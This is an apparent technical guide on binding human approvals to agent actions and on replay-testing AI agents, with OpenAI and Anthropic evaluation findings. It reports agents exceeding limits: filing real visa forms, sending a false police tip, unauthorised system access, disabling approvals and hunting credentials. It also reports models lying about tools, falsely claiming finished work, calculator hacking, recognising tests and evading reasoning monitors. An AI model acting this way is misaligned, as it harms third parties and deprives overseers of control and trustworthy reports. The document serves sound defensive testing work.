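LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has an approval feature that pauses the agent, waits for a person's approval, then runs the stored call without rechecking anything. In 23 test runs where the facts were changed before the agent resumed, LangChain applied 28 writes that were no longer authorized. In matched runs, a check added by Santos-Grueiro refused all 28. The model did not run between the change and the execution, so a more careful model would have made no difference.

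The added check could also be too strict. The test policy tied each approval to the version of the whole record, so an edit to a field the agent never read caused three or four refusals per model. Listing only the facts that matter for a decision avoids this, but someone has to know which facts those are.

An agent can continue a task after a refusal if it has an approved fallback. In a set of coding tasks, permission to publish to the live system was silently withdrawn, and the instructions named a separately approved staging area as the fallback. After the refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the staging area in 11 of 12 runs.

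The complete path through both services, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the time a person takes to decide. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a justification added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy.

### An export whose recipient changes

Suppose a hospital's agent prepares a file of 5,000 patient records for a university laboratory. At 10:00 the privacy officer approves the export. The approval specifies the operation, the laboratory's account number and the digest of the file. It can be used only once and expires at 10:30. It is valid only if the data-sharing agreement is in force, the register of patients' consent is still at version 212, and an earlier job has removed the patients' names. It lapses if anyone cancels the agent's run.

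At 10:10 the agent reads a misleading email and replaces the laboratory's account with a consultancy's. The transfer service checks the request against the approval and rejects it because the account numbers differ. The agent can file a new request, but the privacy officer will see the consultancy's name on it.

The recipient can also change while the request stays the same. If the request names "the university laboratory" and someone edits the directory so that this name points to the consultancy's account, a digest of the request would still match. The transfer service therefore has to look up the account and check it against the approval in the same step that releases the file.

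Now suppose the recipient is correct, but at 10:15 one patient withdraws consent. The file, request and account match the approval. Only the premise about the consent register fails, because the register is now at version 213. If the hospital had not listed the register as a premise, the service would have sent all 5,000 records. The hospital should run these checks in its own outgoing service, the last point where it can stop the data from leaving.

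The hospital may later have to prove to a regulator what the officer approved. Kodathala and colleagues judged that none of the runtimes they audited produces an approval record an outsider could verify. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not an adopted standard, specifies such a record, signed and tied to one exact action.

### What binding leaves unprotected

Binding enforces whatever the approver approved, even if the decision was unwise. If the privacy officer had chosen the consultancy by mistake at 10:00, every part of the justification would have been valid and the records would still have gone to the wrong place. Kodathala and colleagues likewise accept that a person can approve a harmful action even when the card describes it accurately.

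The check also covers only the facts that somebody thought to include. OpenClaw's developers needed several attempts to bind approvals to scripts. Their fix of 7 March 2026 covered shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. A review the next day found two script-running programs that the fix had missed, and GitLab dates the fix for those to 9 March. OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* then reported more such programs, for which OpenClaw had recorded no copy of the script and so skipped the final check. Shu's full binding let through no invalid actions in the earlier test, but it let through 25% of them on a broader set of attacks from another research group, because some of those attacks changed facts outside the binding.

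An approved command can start other programs that the approval does not mention. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, had Claude Code run an approved command to save changes to a code repository. A script in the repository automatically added every modified file first, and in 9 of 20 runs the command saved a file that the approval did not cover. A token tied to the exact command, session and agent made no significant difference, because all three matched the approval. Limiting what the command can reach while it runs, as a sandbox does, addresses this better than a more detailed approval.

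These checks apply only to actions that go through the service that performs them. An agent that finds a password for the hospital's file server, for example, could export data without going through any of them.

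## How are an agent's actions replayed in a test?

A company can use a replay test to look for behaviour like this before giving an agent real access. It can also use one to check whether a new model, prompt or rule would change what the agent does. The results depend on how complete the trace of the earlier run is and which parts of the run engineers repeat.

### What the recording must contain

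Ordinary monitoring logs often leave out too much. tianpan.co's *Deterministic Replay* warns that monitoring may cover only a sample of runs or cut messages short, whereas a replay needs the full text. For an agent that removes duplicate or unused customer accounts, a trace should contain at least the following:

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | The provider may have changed the model since |
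| Everything the model received, including instructions, messages and files | One missing line, such as "keep paying customers", can change the decision |
| Tool definitions | The model chooses tools by their descriptions |
| Every call and result, including errors and retries | A later success can hide a failed first attempt |
| The time | "No login for two years" covers more accounts each day |
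| Random values | New identifiers and login tokens can differ from the recorded ones |
| Permissions, rules and approvals | An agent with read-only access cannot repeat a deletion |
| The state of the data | Someone may have deleted customer 4790 in the meantime |

Some model providers also shorten long conversations on their own servers, so the model may not receive the exact text a company sends. Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the documentation for an agent-management program, says the program logs every such change it can detect and notes which connections make detection impossible.

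Random values are easy to overlook when replaying an agent's actions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email, music and other apps. They executed the code the agent had written in each run, without using a model, and compared the printed output, the database changes and the test's verdict with the originals. All three matched in 42 runs when they set the random-number generator once at the start, and in 68 runs when they reset it before every step.

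Most of the mismatches under the first method were trivial. In 25 runs, the only difference at first was in a message about when a login token would expire, and 24 of these still reached the original database state and verdict. Liu and Lu could not determine the outcome of the other. In four more runs, the output and verdict matched but the database did not. A team that compared only the agent's messages would have rejected the first 25 runs and accepted the other four.

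Even a rerun that matches on all three can lack something that matters later. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. When this run was replayed, one method of setting the random numbers produced the same login token every time, while the other produced 20 different tokens. Both reruns passed every check. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. The change failed in the rerun with identical tokens, because logging out had cancelled the token it used. A copy of the database would not have revealed this, since the system kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory.

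### Three kinds of replay

Engineers can take the model's answers and the tools' results from the recording or produce them again.

| Kind | Model's answers | Tools' results | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact playback | Recorded | Recorded | The code around the model |
| Regenerated replay | New | Recorded, up to the chosen moment | A new model or prompt at one decision |
| Restored-state replay | New | New, from a copy or a simulation | A whole run, even after it departs from the recording |

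*Exact playback* needs no model, so it is fast and gives the same result each time. It suits testing changes to the software that reads the model's tool calls, applies the company's rules and writes the log. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that saves an agent's exchanges with its model provider and plays them back in milliseconds.

To test a policy gate this way, the team has to run the gate itself instead of playing back its recorded decision. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock. The model orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, and the trading tool executes the order. A developer then adds a limit to the tool. Asking the model again might not test the limit, because the model might order the right number of shares this time. Chronicle instead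 plays back the original bad order and runs the new tool code on it to show whether the limit works.

Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file. They made 192 versions of the repaired tools, each with one small change, such as a different comparison. Tests that ran the tool code detected 51 of them, while tests that took everything from the recording detected none. Of the 141 that went undetected, 110 behaved the same on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have found them. The other 31 changed only details that the test ignored, and none let the original unsafe action through. The incidents were simple and used simulated models, but the 110 suggest a general limit: replaying one bad order reveals little about how the tools would handle a slightly different one. A team should therefore add variations of the recorded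 order by hand.

In a *regenerated replay*, engineers give a model a recorded situation and it generates a new response. For example, they might take the moment just before an agent asked to delete customer 4817, give a candidate model the same instructions, messages and earlier results, and look at the call it proposes. No tool has to run, so nothing can be deleted by mistake. However, the recording only has results for calls made in the original run. If the candidate first tries to look up the customer's payments, which the original agent never did, there is no recorded result to give it.

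The team therefore needs a rule for calls that are missing from the recording. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, the documentation for a replay tool called Kitaru, lists options that include stopping the replay, returning a preset result, or returning an error. A poorly chosen preset result can decide the outcome of the test. For example, if every payment lookup returns "no payments", the candidate has a good reason to delete a paying customer.

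In a *restored-state replay*, the agent works on a copy of the data as it stood at the start of the recorded run, or with simulated tools. It can then take different actions from those in the recording and still get sensible results. The copy or simulation has to reproduce the real service's side effects. A simulation of Railway that deleted only the volume, and not its backups, would have made the PocketOS deletion look easy to repair.

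### From choosing cases to blocking a release

Suppose a company wants to switch the agent that manages its customer records to a new model. Several of the steps below follow advice from ZenML and from *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026).

1. Choose cases from real runs. Include routine work, past incidents and requests that the agent should refuse. Irreversible actions are rare in ordinary traffic, so a small random sample may contain none.
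2. For each case, write down which actions are required, allowed and forbidden, before anyone sees what the candidate does.
3. Set up a closed environment with a copy of the data, test credentials and no route to live systems. Try to reach a harmless outside address from it, and confirm that the attempt fails.
4. Run the old version unchanged. If it does not reproduce the recorded behaviour, stop and find out why.
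5. Change one thing, in this case the model, and run each case several times. Restore the data before every run.
6. Compare the tool calls and the final data with the recorded run, and find the first difference.
7. Have someone who knows the work judge each difference. It may be harmless, it may be a fault in the candidate, or the recorded run may have been wrong.
8. Block the release if any run took a forbidden irreversible action, or if nobody can explain a difference. Add every new fault to the set of cases.

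Step 4 checks whether the old version still behaves as it did in its recording. If it doesn't, the team can't tell which later differences come from the new model, and ZenML advises against trusting any comparison built on such a run. Teams are likely to skip this step because rerunning the old version seems to add nothing. The step is possible only until the provider withdraws the old model. After that, the recorded answers still work for exact playback, but nobody can rerun the model.

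### What counts as a difference

Two runs of the same task almost always differ in wording, even when the agent does the same work. pkg.go.dev's *replay* (2026) therefore compares recorded agent sessions by the names and arguments of their tool calls, and ignores the model's prose. It includes calls made by sub-agents and stops at the first difference, because later differences may result from it. The package is missing from the latest version of its module, but the method is simple to rebuild.

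Comparing only the agent's final answers would miss differences in the actions it took. Khatchadourian gave several models 50 invented data faults to investigate. For each fault, the model could repair the data automatically, escalate to a person or quarantine the record. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three of its runs on 84% of the cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool for escalating to a person. If that tool had sent the record outside the company, comparing the final answers would not have revealed the export.

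When the model GPT-OSS 20B was given transaction alerts to judge, it used the same sequence of tools on three cases but reached different decisions. A test that compares only tool names would also miss the difference between deleting customer 4817 and deleting customer 4790, because both actions use the same tool. For irreversible actions, a team should compare the operation, the target and the other arguments, then compare the data before and after the action.

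Strict comparison produces false alarms. The order in which an agent checks a customer's payments and messages usually doesn't matter. Two valid password-reset codes can differ, so the database rows won't match. For each case, the team can list the fields and reorderings to ignore, but it should do this when it writes the expected result, because loosening the comparison after a failure makes it too easy to excuse the candidate.

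### 412 accounts or 419?

Suppose a company's agent closes unused customer accounts. It closed 412 in the recorded run, and in a replay the candidate model proposes to close 419. A tester has to compare the calls in the two runs to find out why the counts differ.

| Call | Recorded run | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List accounts with no login for two years: 430 found | The same |
| 2 | List those with a refund still due: 11 found | The same |
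| 3 | List the rest that have an active subscription: 7 found | Close 419 accounts |
| 4 | Close 412 accounts | |

The first difference is at call 3. The old model left out the 11 customers who were owed a refund, then checked the remaining 419 for active subscriptions and removed seven more. The candidate model skipped the subscription check. One of the seven is customer 4817, who pays every month but never logs in.

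From call 3 onwards, the recorded results no longer apply. The recorded confirmation that 412 accounts closed is for a different request. If the replay software returned it anyway, seven of the candidate's 419 closures would appear to have failed. The candidate might then retry those seven, and the team would be studying a retry caused by its own test.

To find out what the candidate would do next, the team restores a copy of the customer database as it stood before the recorded run and lets the candidate work on it. The candidate closes all 419 accounts in the copy, and the copied billing system cancels seven active subscriptions. The expected result, written beforehand, is that no paying customer's account is closed, so the test fails and the company does not release the candidate.

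If the copy includes a policy gate that blocks the closure of the seven accounts, the gate has passed its test, but the candidate has still failed. The old model did not make this mistake, and with the new one the company would depend on the gate to catch it every time.

A difference of seven could also come from an error in the recorded run. If the old model had missed one page of the list and the seven extra accounts really were unused, the team would correct the expected result and the candidate would pass. Equal counts are weak evidence that a candidate is correct, because one that also closed 412 accounts would fail if seven of them were the wrong ones.

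### Why the same model gives different answers

A model can give different outputs across runs even at temperature zero, a setting engineers often use to make it repeatable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, but the scores themselves can change slightly between runs. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains why.

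Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which the hardware adds the same numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

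Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. In some systems, an expert can take only a limited number of tokens from each batch, and the system handles any excess tokens differently. Other customers' requests in the same batch can then affect the answer. One changed word can lead an agent to make a different tool call, and the result of that call can change its next one, so small differences grow.

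Chawla and Koul mention engineering reports in which one prompt, sent a thousand times, produced dozens of different responses, though they caution against treating this as a general rate. A study described on tianpan.co tested five models with settings meant to make them deterministic and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

Khatchadourian's records show the effect on agents. With the temperature at zero, Google's Gemini Flash gave the same decision in all three runs on 68% of 50 invented transaction alerts. GPT-OSS 20B, run locally with a fixed random seed as well, gave the same decision in all eight runs on 86% of the alerts. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model run with the same local settings, did so on all 50. The true agreement may be lower, because the test software recorded a default decision whenever it could not find one in the model's answer.

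A company can reduce the variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the way requests are batched if it runs its own model, but it has little control over these if it uses a model through a provider's API. Perfect repeatability would not make the model safer, because a model can make the same wrong choice every time. A replay test needs the recorded wrong choice, which exact playback supplies without running the model.

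When a model generates new answers during a replay, one run is not enough, because a candidate that keeps customer 4817's record in the first run may delete it in the fourth. A team comparing two models has to run each the same number of times. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of one answer and a 10% chance of another will give the same answer in all of three runs about 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only about 43%. A new model tested eight times could therefore look less consistent than an old one tested three times, even if the two behave identically.

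### Duplicate calls and correct refusals

Some faults, such as the duplicate payments in the trials by Sah and colleagues, appear only after a crash or a lost confirmation. A team can test for them in a restored-state replay. The simulated service completes a refund and then drops the connection, and the team restarts the agent. The expected result is one refund, however many requests the agent sends. The agent passes if it checks whether the refund went through before trying again, or if it marks the second request as a repeat so that the service ignores it.

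Replay software also needs a rule for repeated calls. Bernstein returns recorded answers in their original order, and by default it aborts if the program makes more calls than it did in the recording. Chronicle also stops when the number of calls to a recorded tool changes, but it does not detect changes in the order of calls to different tools. If an agent backed up a database before deleting it in the recording but deletes it first in the replay, Chronicle would miss the change because the number of calls to each tool is the same.

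In some cases, the correct result is that nothing happens. For example, an impostor may ask the agent to erase somebody else's data, or a user may request an export to a recipient with no data-sharing agreement. The expected result should state whether the agent or the gate should stop the action. If it is the agent, the test fails as soon as the agent proposes the action, even if the gate then blocks it. If it is the gate, the team has to replay a bad request, because a careful model might never produce one.

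The reason for the refusal also matters, because a crash can look like a refusal, as it did in Jing's system. Chawla and Koul's tests avoid this confusion by checking both that the action did not happen and that the intended safeguard blocked it. It also helps to pair each such case with a similar one in which the agent should go ahead, because otherwise an agent that refused every deletion would get a perfect score.

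### When a test has real effects

A replay repeats an agent's actions, so a badly configured one can repeat any damage they caused. ZenML's documentation warns that Kitaru currently passes tool calls through to live tools by default, so replaying a run that included a refund "refunds the card again". A user who wants recorded results has to request them. If the connection fails while a user is creating a replay, the server may have started it anyway, and a second attempt can create a duplicate. With live tools, the same customer could then receive two more refunds.

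Bernstein records calls to the model and has the safer default for replaying them. If the recording lacks an answer, the run aborts unless a user has turned on a special setting that lets the software contact the live model. A replay tool for irreversible actions should treat missing tool results the same way.

Tools may still run for real when a test replays a model's recorded answers exactly. Docker describes recording the exchanges with the model provider but does not mention recording what the tools return, so a tester should check whether the tools run during playback. Docker's example also approves every tool call automatically during recording. That is reasonable for an agent that reviews code, but an agent with permission to delete could do damage while the first trace is being recorded. The trace would also contain no requests for approval, so it couldn't be used to test whether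 the agent stops and waits for them to be answered.

Kitaru sets a marker that the agent's code can read during a replay, which a developer could use to switch off dangerous tools. This is convenient, but the test then runs different code from the live system, and its safety depends on every developer remembering to check the marker. Blocking network access from outside the agent's code protects against both a forgotten marker and an unexpected call. Liu and Lu ran their replays in containers with no network access.

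A replay with live tools can affect real systems, as happened in ordinary evaluations at Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world effect to be minimal.

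During tests, models filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that practice environments had failed to load, but this minor outlet is the only source for that detail. If it is right, the test should have ended when the practice site failed, before the agent could find the real one.

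In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved killing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had directed the model to random websites and told it to complete tasks there. As the headline indicates, the instructions ruled out destructive submissions, but the model sent the form anyway. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks later, which would have been too late to withdraw it if detectives had acted on it.

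Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

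Anthropic has since changed its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is more dependable for replay because it works even when the program fails to detect an attempt. A team can usually accept this restriction, since the trace already contains the web pages the agent read.

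### Personal data in stored traces

Traces contain personal data, so a company needs a fixed retention period and limits on who can open them. Storage costs will rarely prompt anyone to delete old traces, because tianpan.co estimates that a ten-step run takes up only 100 to 200 kilobytes unless it involves large documents.

It is safest to remove personal details before saving the trace to disk. Chronicle replaces sensitive values while it records and keeps the structure the tests rely on. Docker's tool removes the headers that carry passwords and keys, but request bodies can still contain customers' names and messages. Docker's description of the resulting files as safe to store alongside program code therefore holds for the credentials, but not necessarily for customer data.

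Replacements for personal details have to preserve what misled the agent. If customers 4817 and 4790 shared a name and an address, both records need the same invented name and address. Credentials also need fake substitutes, because blanking out the token in the PocketOS case would leave the agent with nothing to misuse.

For large files, tianpan.co recommends storing each document once and putting only its digest in the traces. This saves space and helps when a customer asks for erasure, because deleting the one stored copy removes the text from every trace that refers to it. The agent's quotations from the document remain in the traces, so someone still has to search for those.

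A restored-state replay can expose far more data than the trace does. The agent may have read 30 customer records, while a snapshot of the database holds every customer's records. A team can cut the copy down to the records the test case needs and add enough invented ones for searches to return realistic results.

Changing the model in a replay can itself export customer data. If a company replays last month's cases on a model from another provider, it sends those customers' messages to an organisation that has never held them, perhaps in another country. Blocking the agent's tools does not prevent this, because the data leaves in the prompt. The company has to check that the new provider is on its list of approved recipients before the first test, or run the model on its own machines.

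## How much can a replay test prove?

A model that passes a replay test has avoided harm in the cases the team recorded. The team needs to know how often the model will cause harm in live work, and that rate may differ from the rate in replays. OpenAI has measured this difference for its own models by forecasting their behaviour from replays and checking the forecasts after release.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

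*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a large-scale regenerated replay that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after each message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader (another model with a fixed prompt) labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

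The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned, in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the three forecast releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties because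 its prompts never drew extremist content from any model. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation's lead would narrow to nine out of ten against seven.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder than forecasting the direction. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
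| Falsely claiming to have finished the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors roughly ten times larger. The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, while the old rate was less than a third of the actual one. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was forecast to fall sharply. Instead, its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

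Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test and live environments matter more for agents than for chat, because an agent's next step usually depends on what a tool has just returned.

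Replay did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Its estimate was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better on the average score the researchers had chosen in advance. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. Replay therefore improves most on the simple forecast when a new model behaves differently from the old one, and a company doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

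OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the same limit applied to an agent that makes 1,000 deletions a day, the agent could make almost two bad deletions a year without the test detecting them. Unknown kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common before anyone notices them. For the audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new pattern with at least ten examples. That put the threshold at about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. Calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour the method has had a chance to find in these releases. It was well above this threshold when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release.

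### Public conversations as a substitute

Regulators, customers and academics can't normally see users' private conversations with a developer's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

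The old WildChat conversations gave better predictions than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report that these predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

It worked much worse for six categories closely connected to agents' tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in those six than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. An outside auditor could use conversations like these to compare chatbots, but would need recordings of real agent work to check an agent that deletes customer records.

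### Agents with simulated tools

Williams and colleagues avoided using live tools by having a second model make up the tools' results. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's staff.

The simulating model had four aids. It could see the results from the original run, including failed connections. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up similar calls from other runs, and read from network services without changing them. To measure realism, a judge model saw the real continuation of a run beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, where guessing would give 50%.

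That result is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against the judge over eight rounds, and a believable result can still be wrong. As a stronger check, they replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer replay test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked for a helper that would run every hour to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval of individual actions. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the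 behaviour that led to the PocketOS deletion.

These rates cover only tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could reconstruct, which may leave out work that relied heavily on outside systems. The monitor evaluates the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. This is probably less of a problem for deletions, since OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning.

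### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, which could lead the team to release a dangerous agent. It may also behave worse because it assumes that nothing it breaks is real, and the team could then reject a safe agent.

Replays built from real conversations are hard to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in each of six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

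Simulated tools make a replay easier to recognise as a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original runs, and it gives more weight to the results from the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, though a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

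The UK's AI Security Institute met the same difficulty when it gave Astra simulated security exercises. According to the system card, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 60 runs would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. But models also get this judgement wrong, and the Institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models called parts of a real environment simulated before acting out of bounds.

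A team can at least remove the obvious clues that a replay is a test. Invented customers need ordinary names and plausible histories, because an agent may treat a record called "Test User 3" less carefully than one that looks real.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of making a bad deletion in every replay, and the replays are independent. The chance that all *n* replays are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

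(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

| Clean replays | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad deletions still possible, at 1,000 deletions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
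| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero. But a company with 300 clean replays can't statistically rule out ten bad deletions a day. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a 97% chance of at least one bad deletion in a year. Establishing that rate would take 300,000 replays, which would cost $66,000 at 22 cents each, the average Jing paid for a single model decision. Replaying a whole run costs more.

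The *n* in the formula is the number of replays in which the failure could have happened. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, so a random sample of 300,000 actions would contain about 2,400 irreversible ones. If replaying those produces no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is only 1 in 800. A team can get a tighter bound by sampling recorded deletions directly. But agents can delete things without being asked, as one did at PocketOS. The team therefore also needs to replay ordinary runs, because a candidate may delete something where the old agent deleted nothing.

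#### Near-duplicates

Many replays are not independent. If a team takes 30 recorded cases and runs each ten times, it has 300 replays but only 30 situations. The repeated runs show how much the model's answers vary by chance, but not how it would handle a customer whose record is unlike any of the 30. Three hundred different requests that all follow one template have the same limitation.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of replays:

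*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of replays in each group of similar cases and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs of each case and ρ = 0.5, the 300 replays count as about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every case always gives the same result, they count as 30 and the bound is 10%. A team with a fixed budget therefore learns more about the overall failure rate from a new case than from another run of an old one.

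#### Missed failures and repeated attempts

A grader that misses some failures also weakens the result. If it catches a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*), so a grader that catches half doubles the bound. For deletions, comparing the database before and after the run avoids much of this problem.

A replay test also becomes less reliable when a team reuses it on many versions of a prompt. Suppose the team tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on 300 independent replays each. The chance that at least one version passes with no failures is about 63%, although all 20 are equally unsafe. The team can prevent this by holding back some cases until the final version is ready and using them only once.

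Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Replaying past failures helps a team check its repairs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary work, so it is better to report those results separately.

### What recordings leave out

Replays can only test situations that appear in the recordings, no matter how many are run. If a company connects its agent to a new billing service next month, none of last month's traces will include a call to it. A more capable model can also change what people ask of it, since staff who used to request a list of duplicates may start asking the agent to clean up the whole database. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a jump in model capabilities.

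Recordings can also go out of date when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt could explain part of this. The data an agent handles can change too. For example, an agent that identifies duplicates by email address may work until the company buys a competitor whose customers share family accounts. Researchers at Princeton recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals and deliberately varying them, for example by renaming fields, changing the order of responses or adding faults. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests listing with each test the changes that must trigger a rerun, such as a new model or a new access rule.

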